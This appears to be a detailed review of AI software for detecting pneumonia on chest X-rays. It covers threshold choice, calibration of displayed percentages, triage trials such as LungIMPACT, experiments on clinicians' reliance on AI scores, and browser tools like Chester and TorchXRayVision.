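Lunit developed its product for adults, and Shin and colleagues used Youden's index to adapt it to patients under 19 at a hospital in South Korea. Lunit recommends a cut-off of 15% for every finding. On 4,727 X-rays, the best cut-offs were 11% for a collapsed lung, 14% for consolidation, 15% for nodules and 6% for fluid around the lung. The change for consolidation made little difference, raising sensitivity from 87.3% to 88.2% and lowering specificity from 97.9% to 97.3%.

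The overall figure doesn't show how much results differed between types of X-ray. For consolidation, the best cut-off was 16% on images from portable scanners and 2% on all others. At the standard 15%, the product found 92.1% of consolidations on portable images but only 73.3% on the rest. Lowering the cut-off to 2% for non-portable images raised sensitivity to 92.6% and reduced specificity from 99.5% to 90.0%. Of these 3,126 images, only 135 showed consolidation, so the lower cut-off would find about 26 more cases and cause about 284 more false alarms. That is about 11 false alarms for each extra case, which is worthwhile only if a doctor considers a miss more than about 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

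About 8% of the non-portable images with scores between 2% and 15% showed consolidation, which is weak evidence that the scores were roughly calibrated in that range.

Shin and colleagues then tested the new cut-offs on 2,630 later X-rays. Sensitivity for consolidation on non-portable images still improved, from 80.5% to 94.8%. Most of the gain for collapsed lungs in children aged two or under disappeared. A cut-off of 3% had detected every case in the first set but detected only 60% in the second, compared with 40% at the standard cut-off. Collapsed lungs are rare at that age, so the cut-off was based on a handful of cases and mostly reflected chance.

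### Sorting the reading list

How much a sorted list can help depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose a batch of X-rays is waiting, each takes the same time to read, and the radiologist starts with the highest score. The average patient with pneumonia then waits for this fraction of the session:

π / 2 + (1 − π) × (1 − AUROC)

The formula depends only on the prevalence and the AUROC, so calibration does not matter here. In an unsorted list, patients with pneumonia wait half the session on average. With a prevalence of 2% and an AUROC of 0.80, sorting cuts their average wait to 21% of the session. Other patients wait longer on average, because sorting cannot change the average wait of the whole list.

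Many hospital systems, however, move flagged images to the front of the reading list instead of sorting all images by score, so the threshold matters again. If the software flags a share q of all images and has sensitivity S, the average patient with pneumonia waits for (q + 1 − S) / 2 of the session. For the Munich outpatients, that is 33% of the session at the default threshold, 30% at 0.090 and 36% at 0.044. The wait is shortest at the point where lowering the threshold further would raise the alert rate as much as the sensitivity. Rudolph and colleagues used this rule, which works well for a two-part reading list but poorly for deciding whom to treat.

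The results from Singapore show how over-flagging weakens triage. The software sorted X-rays into four levels according to the findings it detected. It counted a collapsed lung as critical and consolidation as urgent, so a patient with pneumonia would usually be in the urgent group. Sridharan and colleagues asked eight radiologists to read 1,054 X-rays in order of arrival and then, after a four-week break, to read the same X-rays in the software's order with a tool that drafted the reports. In the second session, critical X-rays had a median turnaround of 19 minutes, compared with 64 minutes for normal ones. But 42% of the X-rays were urgent, and their median was 53 minutes, only 11 minutes shorter than for normal ones.

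The study's headline result, a fall in median turnaround from 676 minutes to 56, is much larger. Sorting cannot explain most of this fall, since turnaround also fell by about 90% for normal X-rays. The drafting tool cut the median time per report from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and the radiologists had seen every X-ray before. Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of sorting and drafting, and they did not assess diagnostic accuracy. They also cite a 2023 randomised trial in emergency patients with acute respiratory symptoms, the group most relevant to pneumonia, in which AI assistance did not significantly change workflow efficiency.

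The largest randomised test of sorting alone is the LungIMPACT trial, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. It covered 93,326 X-rays requested by general practitioners at five English hospital trusts. All radiologists and reporting radiographers could see the output of qXR, software from the Indian company Qure.ai. On randomly chosen days, the software also marked suspected abnormal X-rays on the reading list for immediate reporting.

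| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

In LungIMPACT, reports arrived sooner, but patients did not get a CT scan or a diagnosis significantly sooner. Woznitza and colleagues think this was probably because the hospitals lacked the capacity to report X-rays immediately and arrange the next steps. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients straight to CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days. Faster reports may matter more for pneumonia, where treatment can start the same day, but LungIMPACT did not measure that. *The RADICAL Study*, from the University of Glasgow, also tests qXR for prioritising suspected lung cancer.

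LungIMPACT also offers rare data on how often a product and its users disagree. The software and the final report differed on at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays (30.3%). Expert readers reviewed 26,505 of these and recommended some action for 4,994, about 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, but that includes 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.) For lung opacity, the category closest to pneumonia, the experts upheld 7,931 of the software's positive results and rejected 11,284. These figures come only from X-rays with a disagreement, so the software's opacity flag is right more often than this in ordinary use. The trial's planned outcomes included sensitivity, specificity and agreement with readers, but not calibration. A hospital therefore cannot learn from this trial or the Singapore study whether a displayed percentage is accurate.

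Some products cannot speed up pneumonia reports. According to the clearance summary that Innolitics reproduces, the US triage version of Lunit's software flags only fluid around the lung and a collapsed lung, and it does not reorder the reading queue.

### Clearing normal X-rays

Software that clears X-rays without a human reader would save more work than software that only sorts them, and it depends more on the threshold. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a rapid review from January 2026, reports that between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show disease, so most of the reading time goes to normal images.

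*Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* provides the best independent estimate of how many X-rays current research models could clear, based on 466,135 X-rays. For each finding in each dataset, it set the threshold so that a model detected 95% of positive images, then measured how many negative images the model would correctly clear. The two leading models, MAVL and MedKLIP, which combine images with written descriptions of disease, cleared 37% of negative images, averaged over all findings. About four in five of the images they flagged were false alarms.

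The results behind those averages varied widely. Nine models cleared an average of 34% of negatives for findings that spread across the lungs but only 15% for small, local ones, and pneumonia can appear as either. MAVL's specificity was 13 percentage points lower, and a DenseNet's 15 points lower, on hospital collections that the models had not been trained on than on public datasets. Even these results overstate the models' performance, because the benchmark set each threshold using the same images it tested on.

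The risk that a patient with a cleared X-ray is ill also depends on prevalence. If 1% of patients had the disease, software with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 37% would clear about 367 of every 1,000 X-rays, and about 1 in 730 of the cleared patients would be ill. At a prevalence of 20%, it would clear 306, and 1 in 31 would be ill. Validating a threshold in a screening programme therefore does not show that it is safe in an emergency department.

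LungIMPACT gives an idea of what a human reader adds. Of the 558 patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, 55 had an X-ray that the software classified as normal for every finding. The radiology report recorded an abnormality in 22 of these. If the hospitals had let the software issue the normal reports, nobody would have read those 22 X-rays. In another 53 patients, the software flagged an abnormality and the report recorded none, so a second look at those flags might have helped too. The trial's cut-offs were for flagging abnormalities, and a product meant for clearing normal images would use stricter ones.

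Lunit's current product can mark X-rays as normal. According to a one-page description by Lunit (2025), it uses two separate programs, one to look for the target findings and the other to score the whole image for normality. If there are no target findings and the normality score is below a threshold, the software marks the X-ray as normal and fills in a normal report in advance. Such a threshold needs to be checked at each hospital by counting how many of the X-rays marked as normal turn out to show disease.

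In Britain, reporting without a human reader also faces legal obstacles. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists the rules on medical radiation and data protection and the lack of any framework for who is accountable for errors. It also raises the more basic difficulty that radiologists would first have to define "normal". An old scar or a slightly enlarged heart may be unimportant in one patient and the reason for the X-ray in another.

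## Experiments on clinicians' trust and accuracy

Unless software acts alone, its score affects patients only through clinicians' decisions. Clinicians rely on software appropriately when they follow it where it improves on their own judgment and disregard it otherwise. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means giving the software too much weight, as when a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis because the software shows a wrong one. Under-reliance means giving it too little weight, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning.

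Most experiments have tested wrong answers, such as software reporting pneumonia in a patient who has only heart failure, so they provide only indirect evidence about calibration. Software is miscalibrated if, for example, only half of the patients to whom it assigns an 80% probability of pneumonia have the disease. This error can't be detected from a single patient.

### Combining a score with a doctor's own estimate

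Let h be the doctor's probability of pneumonia before seeing the score, s a calibrated score and π the prevalence. If the doctor and the model draw on separate evidence, Bayes' rule gives

combined odds = odds(h) × odds(s) / odds(π)

Dividing by the prevalence odds keeps the prevalence from being counted twice, since h and s both include it. At a prevalence of 20%, a doctor's estimate of 40% and a score of 60% combine to odds of 0.67 × 1.5 / 0.25 = 4, or a probability of 80%. This is higher than either estimate because each is based on separate evidence that raises the probability above 20%.

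A doctor and a model that examine the same X-ray rarely have separate evidence. Suppose a shadow is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. At a prevalence of 20%, a model that detects only this shadow gives a calibrated score of 60%. Suppose also that the patient has no fever or cough, which divides the odds of pneumonia by three. The table shows what the doctor should conclude, depending on what they had noticed before seeing the score.

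| Evidence the doctor had used | Doctor's own estimate | Result of the formula | Correct probability given all the evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow only | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Shadow, and no fever or cough | 33% | 75% | 33% |
| No fever or cough (missed the shadow) | 8% | 33% | 33% |

In the first two rows, the doctor has already taken the shadow into account, so the score adds nothing and the formula counts the shadow twice. In the last row, the score adds new evidence and the formula is right. A doctor therefore needs to know what a score is based on, which a percentage alone does not show.

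### Wrong advice about X-rays and respiratory failure

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but half of the participants were told that they came from an AI system and the others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

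Radiologists were right about 40 percentage points more often with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38 points more often. Where the doctors thought the advice came from made no significant difference to their accuracy, although radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI. Doctors' stated trust in software may therefore be a poor guide to how much they use it.

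These gaps combine the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice, and the experiment cannot separate the two because nobody read the X-rays without advice. Each doctor saw only two cases with wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues report that 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors were wrong in both, and they call these doctors susceptible. The published shares imply that radiologists were right in about half of the cases with wrong advice. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being right in each case, luck alone would make 25% of them wrong both times and 25% right both times. The observed shares were both 28%, so the experiment gives little evidence that some radiologists are consistently more susceptible to wrong advice than others.

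An experiment closer to pneumonia diagnosis did include a baseline without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. Each clinician read nine written cases, according to The Hospitalist, and random assignment determined whether the AI's predictions came with image-based explanations (226 clinicians) or without them (231).

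Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model that researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations did not prevent the drop. If clinicians reacted the same way in practice, a tool biased for more than about 28% of its patients would lower their accuracy overall.

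A model that is systematically wrong about certain patients is also miscalibrated for them, so this experiment is more relevant to calibration than the one by Gaube and colleagues. But the biased predictions pointed to the wrong diagnosis, so the fall in accuracy does not show what would have happened if the model had favoured the right diagnosis with too much or too little confidence.

### Radiologists who saw probabilities

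*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on displayed probabilities. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to read X-rays from a pool of 324 Stanford patients. The AI was the DenseNet-121 that Stanford researchers had trained on CheXpert, and it displayed a probability for each finding. Every radiologist read some X-rays with the AI's probabilities and some without, and some with the patient's clinical history and some without. For each finding, the radiologist moved a slider to give a probability and said whether to treat or follow up. Five chest radiologists from Mount Sinai supplied the reference diagnosis, and a finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%.

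The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (as in pneumonia) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's score with the radiologist's estimate gave an AUROC of 0.88. For bacterial pneumonia alone, the AI ranked patients better than 58% of the radiologists did.

The radiologists used the AI's scores. With AI, the average distance between their probability and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their average error, the absolute difference between their probability and the reference (1 or 0), did not improve significantly. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced the error by 4.0%.

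Radiologists' average performance stayed flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists improved when the AI's score was close to zero and did worse when it was in the middle of the scale. They also improved when their own first estimate was uncertain, and did worse when they had been confident that the finding was absent.

Absolute error is a poor measure for scores in the middle of the scale because, unlike the Brier score, it is not a proper score. If a patient's true risk is 30%, a radiologist who reports 30% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while one who reports 0% has an expected error of 0.30. Moving towards an accurate 30% can therefore increase the measured error. However, treatment decisions also got worse when the AI's score was in the middle, so the measure does not fully explain the harm.

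Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how radiologists combine evidence:

log odds after seeing the score = b × log(likelihood ratio of the score) + d × log(odds from own reading)

An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that excludes evidence the reader has already seen. In the best-fitting version, radiologists treated the score as independent of their own reading, with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. A score that should have multiplied the odds by 6 therefore multiplied them by only about 1.6. So the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also double-counted the evidence it shared with their own reading.

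Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for d = 1, giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make a reader worse off, because the reader adjusts the estimate in the right direction but stops too soon. Double counting, which means treating the AI's score as separate evidence, can make a reader adjust too far or in the wrong direction. They sorted the assessments by how double counting would change the estimate.

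| Effect of treating the score as separate evidence | Share of assessments | Change in absolute error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Smaller losses in three-quarters of the assessments cancelled out large improvements in the other quarter. A hospital could not use these groups to decide when to show a score, because sorting a case requires the radiologist's own estimate and a statistical model of how that estimate overlaps with the AI's.

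The evidence that radiologists under-rely on the AI is weaker than the evidence of double counting. The weights above use the percentages radiologists reported, without adjustment. When Agarwal and colleagues first converted those percentages to the observed frequency of disease, b became 0.60 and d became 0.64, so by this estimate radiologists discounted the AI's evidence only slightly more than their own. The version with double counting still fitted best.

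The AI's calibration is another possible explanation. In the largest part of the experiment, the average displayed score was about 0.31, but the two main findings were present in only about 15% of cases. If both figures cover the same findings, as they appear to, the scores were about twice as high as they should have been. When the score was between 0.2 and 0.6, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although ideally combining the score with their own assessment would have lowered them. Double counting could cause this, and so could taking an inflated percentage at face value. The radiologists had studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, but unless the examples included the diagnosis, they could not have learned how often a finding is present when the AI displays 30%. The experiment did not compare these scores with recalibrated ones, so it does not show how much of the harm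 came from the scores themselves.

Low trust protects a doctor from such errors. Class weighting in the pneumonia-only CheXNet multiplies the predicted odds of pneumonia by about 99. If a patient's correct probability is 5%, a doctor who gives the inflated score full weight arrives at 84%, while one who gives it a weight of 0.26 arrives at about 15%. The same low weight also loses most of the benefit of a calibrated score, so how much a doctor should rely on the score depends on whether anyone has checked its calibration.

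### Differences between radiologists

The effect of AI also varied widely between radiologists. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI on the two main findings. A separate analysis of 140 of the participants, published in 2024, covered all 15 findings for which the AI gave a score. On an error scale of 0 to 100, individual changes with AI ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better.

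The 2024 analysis found no easy way for hospitals to identify the radiologists who need AI and give it only to them. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI did not predict who would benefit. A radiologist's error without AI did not significantly predict this either when the analysts measured error on one set of cases and improvement on another. A naive calculation without this separation suggested that the weakest readers gained most, but this was regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

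The accuracy of the AI's score was a better predictor of how much radiologists gained, with larger gains when the AI's probability was closer to the reference probability. This result supports improving the scores, but it does not show what recalibration alone would achieve, because closeness to the reference reflects both calibration and discrimination.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) measured how well calibrated the radiologists themselves were. It compared the average confidence of each of the 227 radiologists without AI with the share of their yes-or-no judgments that matched the reference. Their average accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence was one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 percentage points more from AI, almost as much as the average gain of 0.52 points. One plausible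 reason is that people who know when they are likely to be wrong are better at deciding when to take advice.

The result is a suggestive but fragile association, so it cannot show that training radiologists to judge their own confidence would help them use AI. The relationship was weaker and no longer significant (p = 0.24) when calibration was measured by a ten-bin ECE instead of the simple gap between average confidence and accuracy. With the simple gap, overconfidence on some cases can also cancel underconfidence on others. The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because a reader who marked every finding absent would probably also have scored above 90%.

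### Changing the displayed confidence

One experiment varied the confidence shown with an AI's advice. In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays from the set that Gaube and colleagues had used. After looking at each X-ray, they saw advice from a simulated AI, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two. The advice came with a confidence level chosen at random between 65% and 94%, and with an explanation, which was either boxes around the important parts of the X-ray or a typical example of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

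The researchers found no evidence that the displayed confidence changed how confident physicians were in their own diagnosis or how useful they found the advice. However, it seemed to influence the effect of the explanations when the advice was correct. In those cases, boxes led to more correct diagnoses than comparison images did, but the advantage was clear for radiologists only when the displayed confidence was below 80%, and for other physicians only when it was 80% or higher. The evidence for this pattern is a three-way interaction that was only just significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.04). The boxes were also drawn more precisely when the confidence was high, so the displayed confidence was not the only difference between high- and low-confidence cases.

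The confidence values shown to physicians were random, so the experiment could not test whether physicians use calibrated confidence. The average displayed confidence, about 80%, was close to the advice's actual accuracy of 75%, but advice shown with 94% confidence was no more likely to be right than advice shown with 65%. Physicians who ignored these differences were therefore behaving sensibly, whether or not they knew it.

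The form of the explanation had a clearer effect than the number. When the advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they did so in 23.6% and 26.1% of cases, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians accepted advice faster when it came with boxes, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that the boxes increased their trust without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

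*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found that annotations on the image helped doctors who were not radiologists. The study covered 223 physicians, according to AuntMinnie's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, but all the advice was correct, so it could not detect over-reliance. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) separated the quality of the explanation from the quality of the answer, and found that explanations helped when both were right or both were wrong. A correct explanation attached to a wrong answer misled users into agreeing with the answer, and a faulty explanation attached to a right answer also reduced their performance. An explanation can therefore lead users to trust a poorly calibrated score more than they should.

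### Percentages, categories or no score

Researchers disagree about whether clinicians should see a percentage. One argument for showing it is that a doctor can use Bayes' rule to combine a calibrated probability with a blood test or the patient's symptoms. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred advice that included its uncertainty and were more likely to follow sensible advice when it did. They also found that doctors were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones. Seeing a calibrated probability of 55% might prompt a doctor who already has doubts to look at the X-ray again. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees raised the danger of software that appears confident when it is wrong. A consultant surgeon feared that a junior doctor would not feel able to question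 it. However, interviews do not measure how clinicians behave when they see a percentage.

The best evidence against showing percentages is that radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did worse with scores in the middle of the scale. A probability should be most useful in those cases, because a plain "yes" or "no" hides the uncertainty. The radiologists had also passed a comprehension test on what the AI's output meant. If people with such recent training count shared evidence twice, a busy doctor is unlikely to do better. But the scores were probably inflated, so this is stronger evidence against showing unchecked percentages than against showing calibrated ones.

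Categories such as "unlikely" and "likely" are easier to read and do not suggest more precision than the model has, but they discard information. The slider in the same experiment labelled probabilities from 10% to 30% "very unlikely". If a missed pneumonia is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act on every patient in that category, though the label does not encourage this. The odds of pneumonia also differ almost fourfold between the two ends of the category, so a doctor cannot combine it accurately with other evidence. Categories still need calibration, because someone has to decide which scores count as "likely". None of the experiments described here randomly assigned clinicians to see either categories or percentages, so they do not test the claim that categories work better.

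Agarwal and colleagues displayed the probability of each finding as a percentage, while the percentage in the 2022 experiment measured confidence in a suggested diagnosis, so the two studies did not test the same format.

Another proposal is to have AI read some patients' X-rays and radiologists read the rest, so that nobody has to combine two opinions. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division of labour for airspace opacity, accounting for the cost of a radiologist's time. When missed findings were given enough weight, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's score, and the AI decided the rest alone. The AI alone did better than radiologists who saw its score when that score was below 0.2, but radiologists did better than the AI when its score was uncertain. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the score.

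This division is best only for radiologists who make the mistakes seen in the experiment. For ideal readers, the calculation would assign many more cases to a radiologist with AI. The division also depends on what the scores mean, which can change with different patients or scanners. A hospital where these differ would need to recheck a rule that lets the AI decide when its score is below 0.2, as it would any fixed threshold. The reference diagnosis was an expert opinion, so the calculation does not account for errors that the experts shared with the AI.

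*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) offers another way to find the patients for whom a radiologist's judgment is worth adding. It groups patients whom a set of algorithms cannot tell apart, then tests whether radiologists' readings still predict the diagnosis within each group. Where they do, the radiologists have noticed something that the algorithms missed. The paper applied the method to 500 X-rays, using eight leading models from a public competition. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so the results probably understate what they could add if they also had the patient's history.

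Gaube and colleagues suggest that software could show doctors advice only when they ask for it. Doctors usually consult a colleague after forming a first opinion, whereas software that displays its answer at once may lead them to look for evidence that supports that answer. Forming a first opinion does not prevent double counting, though. In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists always recorded an estimate before they saw the AI's score, and the researchers included these radiologists' data when they fitted their model of double counting.

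None of the experiments above directly tested the effect of calibration on clinicians. A direct test would keep the X-rays, the model and the ranking of patients the same, and randomly assign clinicians to see raw or recalibrated scores. A third group could see categories based on the recalibrated scores, and a fourth could see no score. The researchers would judge clinicians' treatment decisions, as well as their probability estimates, against diagnoses that do not depend on the X-ray alone.

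### From the laboratory to daily practice

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a display, but doctors learn to trust it under different conditions in a hospital. In the two experiments with eight X-rays, a quarter of the advice was wrong. In a hospital where pneumonia is rare, most alerts may be wrong, as in the earlier example with 21 false alarms for every 4 correct alerts. Doctors who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore alerts, including correct ones. They may also come to trust negative results too much, because nearly all of them are right.

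Eight X-rays are also too few for a doctor to learn what a tool's percentages mean. Suppose a tool displays 30% for patients whose real risk is 15%. Among 40 such patients, a doctor would expect 12 to have pneumonia, but only about 6 would. The doctor could notice this and mentally correct the score, but only after learning the final diagnoses. Experience may therefore correct misplaced trust only in hospitals that give doctors this feedback.

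The participants may not represent the doctors who will use the software. In the 2022 experiment, 166 of the 220 physicians were residents, who are still in specialist training. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists were closer to ordinary practice. They were as accurate as the radiologists who first reported the same X-rays, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. This is some evidence that they took the task seriously, but they had no responsibility for the patients and could not call the treating doctor.

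Studies of routine work can detect changes over time that an hour-long experiment can't. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, when their diagnoses affected real patients. It found that agreement with the AI was asymmetric and changed over time, and that differences between radiologists persisted. But when researchers observe routine work, they usually can't know what the same radiologist would have concluded about the same patient without the AI. Only a randomised trial in daily practice could measure both the effect of a displayed probability and how that effect changes as doctors get used to it.

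## Browser tools, phone photographs and chatbots

Hospital software shows its scores to trained readers. Websites and phone apps can show a pneumonia score to anyone with an image file, and general chatbots will discuss an X-ray with a patient who has never consulted a radiologist. The percentages these tools give need the same calibration checks as a hospital product's, but their users can rarely do those checks themselves.

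### Chester, a classifier in the browser

Cohen, Bertin and Frappier (2019), in *Chester*, describe a free website that they built so that doctors could try out deep learning on chest X-rays and find out where it fails. The site sends the network to the user's browser, and the user's own computer or phone does the calculation, so the X-ray never leaves the device. Chester has three parts:

1. The input check is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It learned from 106,381 chest X-rays shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and it rebuilds other kinds of image badly. If the copy differs too much from the original, Chester treats the image as out-of-distribution and does not process it.
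2. The disease predictor is a DenseNet-121 that gives scores for the fourteen findings in the National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection.
3. The explanation is a map of the pixels that most affect the score.

The predictor closely resembles the fourteen-finding version of CheXNet. Its AUROC for pneumonia was 0.72, the lowest of the fourteen.

Cohen and colleagues tried the input check on 5,232 children's X-rays from Guangzhou, and it tended to mark them as outliers. They wondered whether the images really were unfamiliar or the check was failing. When they made the check stricter, fewer images passed, but the network performed better on those that did. The check therefore seems to remove some images on which the network predicts poorly. A parent whose child's X-ray passes still gets a score from a network developed on another population, and better predictions on the remaining images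 do not establish that their percentages are right.

Moving the network into a browser also changed its output. The converted network itself matched the original's predictions on three images to within 0.00001, but the browser shrinks images by a different method. In a comparison on 20 images, this changed the predictions by 3% on average and by up to 20%. Cohen and colleagues consider the two versions consistent. That is fair for the average change, but a patient whose displayed value moves from 40% to 60% gets the opposite message, and 20 images are too few to estimate how often this happens.

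### How Chester turns a score into a percentage

Chester does not display the network's raw score. Cohen and colleagues first choose an operating point t for each finding, and then convert the score s with two straight lines:

displayed value = s / (2 × t), if s is at most t

displayed value = 1 − (1 − s) / (2 × (1 − t)), if s is above t

The first line rescales scores from 0 to t to the range 0% to 50%, and the second rescales scores from t to 1 to the range 50% to 100%. A score at the operating point, t, therefore always becomes 50%. The paper describes this as a way to "calibrate the output probability".

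The rule does not calibrate the model in the sense of matching probabilities to frequencies, because it does not account for how common the disease is. Its only fitted number is t, which Cohen and colleagues set to maximize Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. These rates are calculated separately for ill and healthy patients, so t does not depend on the ratio between the two groups. If someone removed half of the healthy patients from the data at random, the odds of disease at every score would double, but t and every displayed percentage would stay the same apart from chance.

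Chester displays 50% at a cut-off chosen by Youden's index, which falls where the probability of disease equals the prevalence. A displayed 50% for pneumonia therefore means a risk of 1.2%, that of an average patient in the NIH collection. A raw score of 0.5 from the class-weighted CheXNet means the same thing, so at this point Chester's rule inflates the risk as much as class weights do.

A pneumonia value above 50% is also less alarming than it looks. Suppose the scores of patients with and without the label follow bell curves of equal width, with Chester's AUROC of 0.72. The operating point would then flag about 66% of patients with the label and 34% of those without it. Of 1,000 patients like those in the NIH collection, about 344 would see a value of 50% or more, but only 8 of them would have the label. Another 4 patients with the label would see a value below 50%.

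The rule is useful for putting all fourteen findings on a scale where "above 50%" means "above the chosen cut-off", and it leaves the order of the patients unchanged. A website that showed only "above the cut-off" or "below the cut-off" would convey this without suggesting a probability. The conversion is also reversible, so a hospital that knows the cut-off t can recover the raw scores and fit Platt scaling to them with its own labelled cases.

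### The published settings of a related model

*TorchXRayVision* (2021) presents a free software library of chest X-ray datasets and models, many of them DenseNets like Chester's. Its section on model calibration repeats Chester's formula, citing the earlier work, and describes the result as "a nice calibrated probability output" that lets programmers treat any value above 0.5 as a positive prediction. The operating points again come from Youden's index, calculated on held-out images from the collections used for training. In the paper, users are expected to apply the models to other collections, where the same operating point may no longer be the best one.

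The settings file for one TorchXRayVision DenseNet trained on several collections sets the operating point for pneumonia at 0.0568. The table shows the formula's output for a range of raw scores.

| Raw pneumonia score | Displayed value |
|---|---|
| 0.010 | 9% |
| 0.030 | 26% |
| 0.057 | 50% |
| 0.200 | 58% |
| 0.500 | 73% |
| 0.900 | 95% |
| 0.988 | 99.4% |

The rule multiplies every score below the operating point by 8.8. Above that point, large differences between scores almost disappear. If the raw scores were calibrated, a patient at 0.20 would have about three and a half times the risk of a patient at 0.057, but the display would show 58% and 50%.

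The last row comes from the same file, which also lists the score threshold at which each finding reaches a positive predictive value of 80%. For pneumonia the threshold is 0.988. About 80% of the held-out images that scored at least this high had the pneumonia label, so about one in five was a false alarm. The display shows 99.4% or more for all of these images, which a user would take to mean that at most one in 150 is a false alarm. Most of the error in this range is already in the raw score, and the display rule makes it only slightly worse.

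Even the 80% applies only at the prevalence of the held-out images. The library's tables list 34,239 positive pneumonia labels across six collections with about 686,000 usable images, so about 5% of the images are labelled positive. Many of the others have no definite label, so the share among labelled images is probably higher. If the prevalence in the held-out images was 5%, the same threshold would have a positive predictive value of about 43% in a population where 1% have pneumonia.

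TorchXRayVision also includes a ResNet model, whose operating point for pneumonia is 0.508. A raw score of 0.10 is far below the ResNet's cut-off but well above the DenseNet's, which shows why the developers wanted a common scale. After conversion, both models use 50% as the cut-off, but a score of 70% does not necessarily mean the same risk in both.

Programmers can easily miss the distinction. The getting-started page for TorchXRayVision shows an example output of 0.186 for pneumonia without explaining the scale. If that value has gone through the conversion, as the paper implies, the raw score was only 0.021. On GitHub, danielemolino reported in *High number of false positives on MIMIC-CXR-JPG (threshold 0.5)* that the models flagged an enlarged heart on 1,385 X-rays when only 290 had the label, and consolidation on 1,165 when 552 had it. The user asked whether the outputs were uncalibrated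 probabilities. Youden's index tends to produce too many positives when a finding is uncommon, because it ignores prevalence. Differences in labels or image processing may also have contributed.

The library's paper has the notice "NOT FOR MEDICAL USE" on its first page. A developer who builds a website with the library has to repeat that warning, since visitors will otherwise see only the percentage.

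### Photographs of X-rays

Many people who want to use a web tool do not have the original image file, so they use a phone to photograph a printed film or the image on a clinic's screen. The photograph adds glare, blur, a tilted angle and often moiré, the wavy pattern that appears when a camera records a screen's grid of pixels.

*CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight models from a public competition on phone photographs of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. A physician photographed each X-ray on an ordinary monitor, taking at most five seconds per picture. The average AUROC over five findings was only 0.016 lower on the photographs than on the original images. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well yes-or-no answers agree with the truth on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.570 to 0.534. All eight models did significantly worse on photographs,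 and three did significantly worse than radiologists who read the original images. Pneumonia was not one of the five findings. For consolidation, the finding closest to it, the AUROC was 0.918 on the originals and 0.914 on the photographs, a difference that chance could easily explain.

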